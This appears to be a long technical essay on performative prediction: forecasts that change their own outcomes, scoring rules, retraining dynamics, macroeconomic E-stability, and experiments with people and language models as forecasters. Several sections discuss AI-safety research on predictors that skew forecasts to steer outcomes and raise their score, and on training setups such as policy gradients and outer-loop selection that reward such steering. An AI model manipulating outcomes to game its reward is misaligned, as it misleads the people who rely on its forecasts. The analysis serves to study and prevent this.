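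The largest error falls again once the slope exceeds 0.5. The influence term then grows faster than the accuracy term as the forecast moves away from the truth, so no compromise between them is stable and the predictor forecasts 0% or 100%. Stronger influence brings the outcome closer to that extreme forecast, which shrinks the error. The error is therefore largest, at about 25 points, when the public follows the forecast halfway. A small error can mean that the predictor has either little influence or a great deal.

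For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions. For each function, they randomly drew the outcome probabilities that would follow if the predictor announced each of the five outcomes as certain. Any other forecast led to an average of these, weighted by the probability the forecast gave each outcome. They dropped 52 cases in which the calculation did not finish within two minutes, leaving 948.

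| Measure, over 948 cases | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best forecast to the truth | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the best forecast to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Wrongly moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. An error of that size would matter to most readers of a forecast.

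The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even forecast (0.41) than with L, the strength of the influence (0.31). This fits the formula, in which the forecaster's stake grows as the forecast moves further from even. The general bound, which uses only L, was very loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A version that also uses the position of the best forecast exceeded the error by only 0.06, but calculating it requires seeing the forecast first.

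These averages are weak evidence about real predictors. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies that L averaged about 0.56, so changing a typical simulated forecast moved the outcome by a large fraction of that change. Few published forecasts have that much influence. The simulations also assume that the predictor knows the response function exactly and finds the best report. A predictor that underestimates its influence would overshoot less.

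### Raising the price of inaccuracy

Since the error depends on the ratio g/g′, a designer can limit it by choosing a scoring rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere, at least when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use an *exponential* rule, with g(p) = e^(Kp) for some large number K. Because g′ = Kg, the ratio is 1/K at every forecast and the error is at most L/K. Raising K can therefore make the error as small as desired.

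The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport then varies enormously with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 0.25, K must be 25, which makes the penalty for a given small misreport about 270,000 times as high near 75% as near 25%. A misreport that costs a human forecaster one cent near 25% would cost about $2,700 near 75%. For the bank-run function, where L is about 1.25, K would have to be 125, and the ratio would have 28 digits.

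Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that keeps the error below a small ε, for all response functions with a given L, must have stakes that vary exponentially in 1/ε. Their proof places a steeply falling response function at successive positions along the probability scale. To keep the best report close to the truth at each position, the forecaster's stake must grow by at least a fixed proportion over each short stretch, and this growth compounds. With L = 1 and a permitted error of one percentage point, the stake must grow by at least half over every two percentage points, across a large part of the scale.

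Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained on such a rule might forecast poorly wherever the stakes are low. An experiment with a rule far less uneven than the exponential one above gives this some support. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model separately with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward, using about 7,000 questions about already resolved news events. The forecasts could not affect the outcomes, so the ideal report was the same under all five rules. One rule concentrated its penalties around 50%, where they were over a thousand times as heavy as at 10%. The model trained on it had a calibration error (the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.095, compared with between 0.043 and 0.057 for the other four trained models and 0.110 for the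 untrained model. For most of the rules, including the uneven one, Turtel and colleagues trained only one model, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Under the exponential rule, the predictor can also still choose between fixed points. Its stake in a run is positive at every forecast, so it always favours the highest fixed point, which is the worst one for the bank. With K = 125, it would forecast about 91% and be right to within half a percentage point. The mirror image of the rule would make it favour the lowest fixed point instead, as G = (1 − p)² did in the previous section.

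### Why three outcomes defeat every scoring rule

With three or more outcomes, even uneven stakes do not help. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given strength of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out.

Forecasts with two outcomes and forecasts with three differ in the directions in which they can be wrong. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down a line, and the forecaster's stake points along the same line. A steep exponential rule makes the penalty for any movement large compared with the stake. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it, with contour lines along which its height is constant. The forecaster's stake points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour, but the forecast can also move sideways along the contour.

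Suppose the public reacts to a sideways movement in the forecast by shifting the true probabilities uphill. The forecaster then misreports sideways to gain height. The ratio of the sideways penalty to the stake depends only on how sharply the contour bends. Making the whole surface steeper increases both in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Sharper bends would raise it, but a contour that encloses a good part of the triangle can't bend sharply all the way round. The proof finds a fairly straight stretch of contour and builds a response function that exploits it.

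The error that the proof guarantees is small, roughly 0.013 times L when influence is weak, or about a third of a percentage point for L = 0.25. So the theorem rules out perfect accuracy as a design goal for forecasts with several outcomes, but some rule might still keep the error small enough for practical use. The theorem does not apply to the method from the previous section that penalizes only estimated error, because that method needs more than one outcome for each forecast and so is not an ordinary scoring rule.

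### Adding an audit

An audit can also counteract the influence term while the forecaster still receives an ordinary score. Chan works out this case for the Brier score and the same straight-line reaction. The expected penalty from the audit is proportional to the squared distance between the forecast and p*, the probability that would have held without a forecast.

Write m for the size of this cost relative to the Brier penalty, so that m = 1 means that both charge the same for a given distance. In this notation, Chan's formula for the best report is

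p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2m + 2 − 4α)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and the audit is heavy enough to keep the denominator positive. With α = 0.25 and no audit, the formula gives the 65% and 95% of the first table. An audit with m = 1 lowers these to about 61.7% and 85%. Heavier audits bring the report closer to p*, but no finite audit removes the overshoot, except where p* is 50% or the forecast is already at 0% or 100%. The reason is that a squared penalty is flat at its lowest point. The first small step away from honesty costs almost nothing, while the influence term rewards that step at once.

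The fixed salary in Chan's proposal removes this problem because it gives the forecaster no stake in the outcome. The influence term is therefore zero, and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, however weak the audit is.

The audit then has to do everything that the scoring rule used to do, and Chan acknowledges that its penalty depends on knowing the truth. An auditor who knew the truth would have little need of a forecaster. Without that knowledge, the auditor might find an inaccurate forecast just as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also assumes that the expert already knows the probability, but real experts have to work it out and need a reason to make the effort.

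## How repeated training settles on a self-consistent forecast

Every error in the previous section came from the influence term, the gain a predictor makes by changing the outcome. Much ordinary training leaves that term out. Suppose the newspaper's staff don't know about response functions. Each month they fit a new model to the latest forecasts and outcomes, then print the probability it gives. This training doesn't reward the model for influencing depositors. The forecasts can still reach a fixed point, because each new model corrects towards outcomes that the previous model's forecasts helped to cause.

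### Best for the data it brings about

Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt built their 2020 theory of this feedback around *stability*. A model is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe stable models as the fixed points of retraining, since a developer who retrains one on that data gets the same model back.

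A single forecast p* is stable if S(p, f(p*)) is highest at p = p*. This test scores every alternative forecast p against the outcome probability that p* produces, whereas a score-maximiser judges each forecast against the probability that the forecast itself would produce.

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any given outcome probability q, the only best report is q itself. This is the definition of a strictly proper rule.
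2. When the paper has printed p*, the outcome probability is f(p*), so the only best report is f(p*).
3. Therefore p* is the best report if and only if p* = f(p*).

In the previous section, a report of 65% scored higher than an honest report of 60% because it raised the chance of a run. The stability test holds that chance at 60%, so the 65% report scores lower than the honest one (0.515 versus 0.52).

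Stability is also much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can certify that a model is stable by confirming that it is the best fit to its own data. Certifying that a model maximises its score would require knowing how the public reacts to every other model too.

### Leaving out the influence term

Most machine-learning systems improve by small steps rather than by a complete refit. Each step follows the slope of the score, which the previous section split into an accuracy term and an influence term. Treating the outcome probability as fixed leaves only the accuracy term and gives the *stop-gradient* update:

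new p = p + η g′(p)(f(p) − p)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and a forecast that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stops at its edge. The name comes from a function in programming libraries such as TensorFlow, which lets a developer use a quantity in a calculation while treating it as a constant when working out slopes. Ordinary gradient ascent on S(p, f(p)) uses the whole slope:

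new p = p + η [g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p) g(p)]

The influence term can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the newspaper starts at 55% under the quadratic rule. The true probability of a run is then about 53.8%, so the accuracy term is about −0.05, and small stop-gradient steps lower the forecast until it reaches 10%. The influence term is about 0.25, because the newspaper scores slightly better when a run occurs and a higher forecast makes one more likely. The full slope is therefore positive, and ordinary gradient ascent from the same starting point raises the forecast to 100%.

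A developer can make the stop-gradient update without knowing f. Under the quadratic rule, differentiating the score on one morning's outcome gives 4(1 − p) after a run and −4p after a quiet day. With a learning rate of 0.01, the forecast moves 4% of the way towards 100% after a run and 4% of the way towards 0% after a quiet day. A forecast of 55% therefore moves to 56.8% or 52.8%. A run has a probability of 53.8%, so the average result is slightly below 55%, which is exactly where the stop-gradient update would put it.

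The influence term is missing because the developer differentiates the score after the outcome has occurred. By then the outcome is a fixed yes or no, and changing the forecast can't alter it. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the order of differentiating and averaging matters. Averaging the slopes of the observed scores gives the stop-gradient update, whereas taking the slope of the average score brings the influence back. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2020) studies this kind of sample-by-sample training for models in general and describes the stable model it leads to as an equilibrium between the model and the population's response.

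### The oracle game

In a post that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, Treutlein and Hudson present the same idea as a game, which they call the *oracle game*. Two players move at the same time. One picks the forecast p and receives the score S(p, q). The other picks q, a belief about how likely the event is, and does better the closer q is to f(p).

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The forecaster's best choice is p = q, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. The other player's best choice is q = f(p). Both conditions hold only if p = f(p), so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points, and the bank-run game has three of them.

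The result depends on both players moving simultaneously. If the forecaster moves first and the other player replies with f(p), the forecaster can anticipate the reply, so it chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)). This produces the overshooting forecasts described in the previous section.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the two players could be parts of one AI system, with one part maintaining a picture of the world and the other turning it into a forecast. Training on historical data might produce such a system. The model can learn how the world works, including how people respond to forecasts, and can learn to report what it believes. Its forecasts during training can't change the historical record, so training never rewards it for steering the outcome. The model might therefore not learn to steer, but Oesterheld and colleagues caution that on new questions a model may pursue a different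 objective from the one its training rewarded.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied the same choice as a question about rational belief. In 2013 Hilary Greaves examined cases where the truth of a proposition depends on how strongly someone believes it, and compared several rules for choosing the belief. Under an *evidential* rule, the person judges each possible belief by how accurate it would be if they held it, which means maximising S(p, f(p)), where f is the response to the belief. Under a *causal* rule, the person considers only what the belief would cause and treats everything else as settled.

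Suppose a psychologist has read your character, predicted what you would believe about the chance of an event, and set the chance to match. Your belief is then evidence about the chance but doesn't cause it. A causal reasoner takes the chance as given and chooses the most accurate belief about it. But that choice is new evidence about the chance, so the reasoner may want to revise the belief. In the *deliberational* version of the causal rule, the reasoner keeps revising until the belief still looks best once it is held. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that this version yields the equilibria of the oracle game, while the evidential rule yields the score-maximising forecast.

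This result is less useful for bank runs than it seems. A printed forecast causes withdrawals, so an ordinary causal reasoner would account for that effect and overshoot too. The match with the oracle game holds only if the predictor treats the link between its forecast and the outcome as non-causal.

Greaves's best-known case has the same difficulty. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each will certainly come out if she is sure that no child is in front of her, but only with probability one half if she is sure that one is. Under a squared penalty for each proposition, honest beliefs give her a penalty of 0.25 for each of the ten children, or 2.5 in total. If she denies that the first child is there, her penalty is 1 for that false belief and 0 for the other ten, whose arrival she can predict perfectly. Her belief causes the children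 to come out, so a causal rule counts this gain too. Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal theory deals well with most of the cases, but that no theory of this type gives the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

### The starting point picks the fixed point

One equilibrium of the oracle game is 60%, but training almost never ends there. With any strictly proper scoring rule, each retraining sets the new forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced, so the sequence runs p, f(p), f(f(p)) and so on. The table shows two sequences for the bank-run function.

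| Rounds of retraining | Starting from 55% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

Close to a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so forecasts near either point move closer to it each round. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so a forecast one point away is about 1.2 points away after the next round and continues to move further away. Retraining takes any starting forecast below 60% to 10% and any above 60% to 90%.

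Repeated training does not settle on the middle forecast either, because f crosses the diagonal from below there. Score maximisation rules out the same forecast for a different reason. If f had five crossings, it would cross the diagonal from above at the middle one, and small training steps could settle there even though that forecast would not maximise the score.

Under the rule G = p², a score-maximiser would pick 90% over 10% wherever it began, whereas repeated retraining goes to 10% if it starts at 55%. Treutlein and Hudson count this as an advantage, since the system doesn't use its choice of fixed point to pursue a goal. But this only partly protects depositors. A paper that began at 65% because of one bad winter would end up with runs on nine mornings in ten, even though nobody had aimed at that result.

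Training on one morning at a time makes the result partly random. At the earlier learning rate of 0.01, three runs in a row would push a forecast of 55% past 60%, and training has about an 18% chance of starting this way. Later outcomes might bring the forecast back below 60%. Smaller steps make an accidental crossing less likely but slow training.

All of this assumes that the response function stays the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory has no memory, so the public reacts to the twentieth model as it would have if that model had come first. The assumption would fail if depositors remembered last week's queue and reacted differently because of it.

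### Full retraining and small steps

The two ways of training can disagree when the public defies the forecast strongly. Suppose that drivers leaving a concert react to the announced chance of a jam by

f(p) = 1.5 − 1.5p

with the result capped at 100%. The only fixed point is 60%, where the slope is −1.5. Starting from 62%, repeated retraining gives 57%, then 64.5%, then 53.25%, then about 70%. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, and within a few more rounds the system is announcing 100% and 0% on alternate nights.

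If the system instead moves only a fifth of the way to the new probability each night, its forecast approaches 60%. When it announces 62%, the resulting probability is 57%, five points lower, so the next announcement is 61%. The one after that is 60.5%, and the distance from 60% halves every night.

So repeated retraining settles on a fixed point if the slope there lies between −1 and 1, whereas small gradient steps need only a slope below 1. A steeply falling response makes retraining overshoot, which shorter steps correct. Shorter steps don't help at the bank's 60%, where f pushes the forecast away from the fixed point and a shorter step only moves it away more slowly. Treutlein and Hudson prove the small-step condition for any strictly proper scoring rule with g′ above zero at the fixed point. How short the steps must be depends on the slope. For this road, any step less than four fifths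 of the way to the retrained forecast would do.

### When retraining must converge

These conditions describe what happens near a fixed point. The theorem that Perdomo and his co-authors proved in 2020 covers every starting point and applies to models with many parameters, such as a bank's credit model. It uses three numbers:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. If two models differ by a distance d in their parameters, the data they bring about differ by at most εd. The measure for the data is the *earth mover's distance*, the least total effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it goes.
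- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model's parameters vary.

The feedback strength is ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

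If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss on those data differ by at most βεd. The best model for each dataset is where the slope is zero. Because the loss curves by at least γ, a shift of βεd in the slope moves that point by at most βεd/γ, which is ρd. When ρ is less than 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

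For a single forecast under the quadratic rule, β equals γ, so ρ is the Lipschitz constant L. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the bank, where L is about 1.25, or to the steep road, where it is 1.5. Retraining still converges at the bank, but to either of two forecasts. The road has only one fixed point, and retraining never converges to it.

Farina and Perdomo restate the theorem along with the result for sample-by-sample training. Under a slightly stronger condition on the loss, the expected squared distance to the stable model in such training falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They also recall examples in which retraining fails when any one of the theorem's assumptions is violated, because the loss has flat stretches, its slope jumps, or ρ is above 1.

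Six years later, this is still the standard condition, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from it. But it is a worst-case condition, so retraining may still converge when ρ is above 1. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, β has no upper limit because the slope of the loss grows without bound as forecasts approach 0% or 100%. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee convergence under that rule, however weak the public's reaction is, even though retraining produces exactly the same sequence of forecasts as under the quadratic rule.

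Retraining can also converge when the loss isn't convex in the model's parameters, as is the case for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves this with a modest change to the sensitivity assumption. The strict curvature requirement therefore comes from one way of measuring the public's reaction rather than from retraining itself.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a low loss. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* notes that stable models can have a low loss when the loss function is strongly convex and the sensitivity is reasonably small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model, even with small effects and a well-behaved loss function.

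Suppose the event's probability rises linearly with the forecast, with a slope of 0.6, and the only fixed point is 50%. Retraining is then certain to converge to 50%, which scores 0.5 under the quadratic rule. Every other forecast scores higher. A forecast of 100%, for example, makes the event 80% likely and scores 0.6. Retraining therefore leads to the worst possible forecast for a company that wants a low loss, even though it is the only correct one for a reader who wants the truth. Its score is low only because the event is as uncertain as a coin toss.

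### A threshold with no fixed point

Retraining can't settle on a fixed point if none exists. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the 2020 paper in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. When the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining sets the prediction to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining sets the prediction back to 1, and it alternates between the two forever.

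The score-maximising announcement is one half, which brings about an outcome of 1 and gives a loss of a quarter. This announcement is unstable because anyone who looked at the resulting data would switch to announcing 1.

Small steps reduce the swings but don't remove the error. A model that moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome ends up alternating between about 47% and 53%. The announcements look steady, and the outcome is 1 exactly half the time, but each day's outcome is certain, so the announcement is off by about 50 percentage points. Randomising between models can guarantee that long-run balance.

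Thresholds of this kind are common because institutions act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils become eligible for help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Their actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so the sensitivity ε has no finite value there and the convergence theorem does not apply.

### Expectational stability in macroeconomics

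Macroeconomists had faced the problem of choosing among fixed points much earlier, because many models with rational expectations have several equilibria. In *Adaptive Learning and Expectational Stability*, Evans and Honkapohja (1992) ask how people who start without rational expectations could arrive at them, and which equilibrium the economy will follow if there are several.

They responded by replacing perfect foresight with learning. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, justify this on the principle that people in a model should be about as smart as economists. The people in the model forecast by fitting simple statistical models to past data, and they update their estimates as new data come in. Let T(φ) be the rule that the economy actually follows when everyone believes the rule φ. A rational-expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of T. It is *expectationally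 stable*, or E-stable, if beliefs that start nearby return to it when they move gradually from φ towards T(φ). This gradual adjustment is the small-step training from the bank example, with T in place of f.

The standard illustration is the cobweb model, which Muth used in his 1961 paper. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price, so a high expected price leads to a large harvest, which lowers the actual price. Suppose each extra dollar of expected price lowers the actual price by $1.50. If farmers expect last season's price, a price one dollar above equilibrium leads to one $1.50 below it, then $2.25 above it, and the swings keep growing. If they expect the average of all past prices, each new season moves their expectation by less, and the expectation converges to the equilibrium price. The equilibrium is E-stable because the slope of actual price against expected price,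 −1.5, is below 1.

*Rationalizability, Strong Rationality and Expectational Stability* (Evans and Guesnerie, 1992) connects the stricter condition, a slope between −1 and 1 so that repeated rounds of expectations converge, with whether rational people could work out the equilibrium by thought alone. Each person reasons about what others will expect, then about what others will expect given that, and so on. Evans and McGough describe the requirements for reaching the equilibrium this way as potentially quite strict. In the cobweb example this reasoning would diverge, although people who averaged past prices would find the equilibrium.

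A newspaper could also learn by averaging, printing the share of past mornings on which runs occurred. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a related method, the "backwards-facing oracle" that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018, which trains on its average score over all past outcomes. They prove that if its forecasts converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is a fixed point. Under plain averaging, the first few mornings would strongly influence whether the forecast settles at 10% or 90%, because a new outcome changes a short record far more than a long one.

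E-stability matters for policy. Evans and McGough cite James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra, who showed in 2002 that a central bank must choose an interest-rate rule that lets people learn the equilibrium the bank is aiming for. Having only one equilibrium is not enough. Some rules are consistent with the best possible equilibrium but make learning unstable, so the economy never reaches it. The same caution applies to the proposal to use an oracle only where a single, safe fixed point exists, since the steep concert road has a single fixed point that retraining does not reach.

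The two settings differ in whether a single forecaster can move the outcome. No single farmer's expectation moves the market price, so each farmer is correct to treat the price as given. A newspaper or an AI system that everyone reads does move the outcome, and treats it as fixed only because of how its developers train it.

With several quantities to forecast, the slope becomes a matrix. According to the lecture slides *Adaptive Learning*, a fixed point is E-stable when the matrix's eigenvalues all have real parts below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions. Small gradient steps under the quadratic rule need the same condition to converge, because that rule penalises errors equally in every direction. Other rules can penalise errors much more in some directions than in others, which changes the path of training. With three or more outcomes,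 the scoring rule can therefore affect which fixed points training settles on. Similarly, the economics paper *Convergence of adaptive learning and expectational stability* gives a simple linear model in which people learn by gradient steps and converge to equilibria that are not E-stable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, training in small steps converges to a fixed point from nearby if the strength of the forecast's influence there is below γ/β, where γ and β are here the least and greatest curvature of G at that point. This ratio is 1 for the quadratic rule and close to zero for a rule with very uneven curvature, so the guarantee is much weaker for the rules with extreme stakes that the previous section used to force accuracy.

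### Training methods that restore the influence

The stop-gradient is a by-product of how developers compute the update, so they can remove it unintentionally by changing the method. Oesterheld and colleagues identify several methods that remove it.

*Policy gradients* are a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The system varies its outputs at random, and the update makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the paper sometimes prints 55% and sometimes 57%. Depositors react to each, and the average quadratic scores are about 0.503 and 0.508. The update favours 57%, although 55% is already too high. Each reward includes the effect of its own forecast on the people who read it, so comparing the rewards brings in the influence term.

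Developers often train language models both with and without a stop-gradient. Pretraining has one because it differentiates the score on text that already exists, while reinforcement learning with a scoring rule as the reward has none. The difference has no effect on questions about events that are already over, because forecasts can't influence them. But if the rewards came from live forecasts that people acted on, the same reinforcement learning code would push the model towards the score-maximising forecast.

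A system can also learn a Q-function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of the score each forecast earns. After enough trials of every forecast, the estimates approach S(p, f(p)), and the system outputs the forecast with the highest estimate. For the bank under the quadratic rule, that forecast is 100%.

Some developers deliberately take the predictor's influence into account. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes a two-stage method that first models how the population responds and then finds the predictor with the lowest loss according to that model. This improves on retraining for a company that only wants a low loss, but a newspaper that used it would print the misleading forecasts described in the previous section.

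An *outer loop* is harder to notice. Suppose the paper's staff run many versions of the training program, with different settings and starting points, and keep the one with the highest total score over a year. Even if every version uses a stop-gradient, the comparison between them does not, because each version's total reflects the outcomes that its own forecasts caused. If the bank's top fixed point were at 92%, a version that started at 65% would settle at that point and eventually score about 0.853 a morning, against 0.82 for one that settled at 10%, so the staff would keep the version that brings about runs. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if one of the candidates happened to maximise S(p, f(p)) directly, the search would select it over all the versions that settle on honest forecasts.

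## What experiments and deployed systems show about these feedback loops

In the newspaper's feedback loop, the printed forecast changes what depositors do, and what they do changes the next forecast. Most measurements outside the laboratory cover only one of these effects. The best tests of the whole loop come from economics experiments in which researchers pay people to predict a price that their own predictions determine.

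### Two markets with the same fixed point

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares markets where high forecasts raise the price with markets where they lower it. According to their working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), the experiment took place in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students, in 13 separate markets of six people each. Each participant forecast the price 50 times in a row and earned up to half a euro per forecast, depending on accuracy. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other participants' forecasts or the formula that set the price.

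In seven of the markets the formula was

price = 60 + (20/21)(average forecast − 60)

plus a little random noise. This is *positive* feedback, as in a stock market, where people buy what they expect to rise. The other six markets had a minus sign in place of the first plus. This is *negative* feedback, as in the cobweb model of farming. Both formulas have the same single fixed point, 60, and the same Lipschitz constant, about 0.95. By Banach's theorem, people who simply repeated the last price would approach 60 in either market, halving their distance from it about every 14 periods.

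The participants did much better than that under negative feedback. Prices swung widely at first, but in most groups they settled near 60 well before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, the six forecasts in a group moved close together almost immediately, often after a single period, but at the wrong price. Prices in most of these markets then drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two they seemed to hover above it.

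The penalty for error explains much of the difference. Suppose everyone forecasts 70. Under negative feedback the price is about 50.5, and an error that large earned nothing. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, so each forecaster is off by half a unit and earns 1,294 of a possible 1,300 points, ignoring the noise. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, calls such prices "almost self-fulfilling". Only 60 is exactly right, but when the slope of f is close to 1, every forecast is nearly right, so people have little reason to correct it.

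The way people revise their forecasts also matters. Hommes describes a model in which people switch between four simple rules, favouring those that have recently predicted well. One rule moves the forecast 65% of the way towards the last price. Under negative feedback, this cuts the distance from 60 to about 27% of its previous size each period, because the price overshoots 60 and the forecast moves only part of the way towards it. Under positive feedback, 97% of the distance remains. When Hommes and a co-author fitted the model to the experiments, more than 90% of the people in the model were using this rule within 20 periods under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, most came to use rules that extrapolate the latest trend, which predict well there because everyone else is using them.

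### Bubbles, in the laboratory and outside it

In a related experiment from 2008, today's price was the average forecast of tomorrow's price plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. The fixed point was again 60. Participants could have calculated it from the dividend and the interest rate, but their forecasts didn't settle there. In one market the price rose above 900 before forecasts hit a hidden cap of 1,000 and the price crashed.

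An earlier version of this experiment included computer traders who always forecast 60 and whose share of the market grew as the price moved away from 60. At a price of 160, they made up about 39% of the market. In the markets that Hommes shows from that version, prices stayed roughly between 45 and 75. Some converged and others kept oscillating, so the computer traders prevented large bubbles but did not ensure that people found the fixed point.

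Hommes also reports an estimate from real share prices, obtained by fitting a model with two kinds of investor to the S&P 500 index from 1950 to 2012. One kind expects prices to return to their fundamental value, and the other expects them to move further from it. The combined strength of the feedback, which plays the role of the slope of f, stayed between 0.96 and 1 until the 1990s and exceeded 1 for several quarters during the dot-com bubble. Nobody varied investors' expectations experimentally, so these numbers depend on the model being right, but they suggest that slopes close to 1 also occur outside the laboratory.

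### Language models as the forecasters

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the 2009 comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the students. Six copies of a model forecast for 50 periods, with instructions close to the original ones. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 reached the fixed point in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25, compared with about ten for people. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled at a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings.

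These results depended on how much of its own earlier reasoning a model had access to. GPT-4 always had the full price history. It converged when it also had its last three answers, but with only the latest answer it failed to converge under either kind of feedback.

The models' written explanations also show how one GPT-3.5 bubble ended. In period 39, one copy's explanation predicted that the price would keep rising, but its forecast was 2.5 lower than its previous one. The lower forecast stopped the rise, and over the next few periods the other copies' forecasts began to follow the price down. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the turning point to randomness in the model's output.

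By 2026 the range of behaviour was much wider. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran the 2008 asset market with 15 language models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fixed point, for at least three periods. The table gives some results for markets where all six forecasters were the same model. A forecaster counts as biased if its forecasts differed systematically from the prices that followed.

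| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average peak price | Share of forecasters biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 75% |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 0% |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, seven formed none but made biased forecasts, and three settled at or very near 60. More reasoning ability did not always help, as Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning mode on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model can extrapolate a trend but cannot work out the fundamental price.

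Other studies had found that language models have a calming effect. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that the models did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders form. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI agents in herding experiments relied more on private information than on market trends. The 2026 experiment covered a wider range of models, which makes it hard to defend any general claim that AI forecasters steady a market.

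Mixing the models made the outcome unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues ran one market 50 times with six different models, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own. About half of the runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods.

They also placed a single Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned little, so it switched to predicting what the other forecasters would predict. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, and bubbles rose and burst slightly faster than in markets of Qwen alone. In the same position, GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60, but it adapted more cautiously. It earned 320 points, and bubbles took longer to form. Abandoning 60 was reasonable in both cases, because that forecast is self-consistent only if the others make it too, and a forecaster with a sixth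 of the influence cannot hold the market at the fixed point alone.

In these experiments, forecasts affected prices and prices fed back into later forecasts, but the models were not retrained. Each model received the latest prices in its instructions, so the results concern how models reason about feedback and do not test the convergence theorem for retraining. Some models had also been exposed to the experiment before. When asked, Gemini-3-Flash, o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the original study from its instructions, although none could report how high prices rose in the human bubbles. Prior exposure may therefore partly explain Gemini's steady forecast of 60.

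### A false chart in a music market

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested Merton's idea that a false belief can make itself true by planting one in an online music market. There, 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Once the songs had a real order of popularity, the researchers reversed it for some visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. After that, real downloads were added to these false counts.

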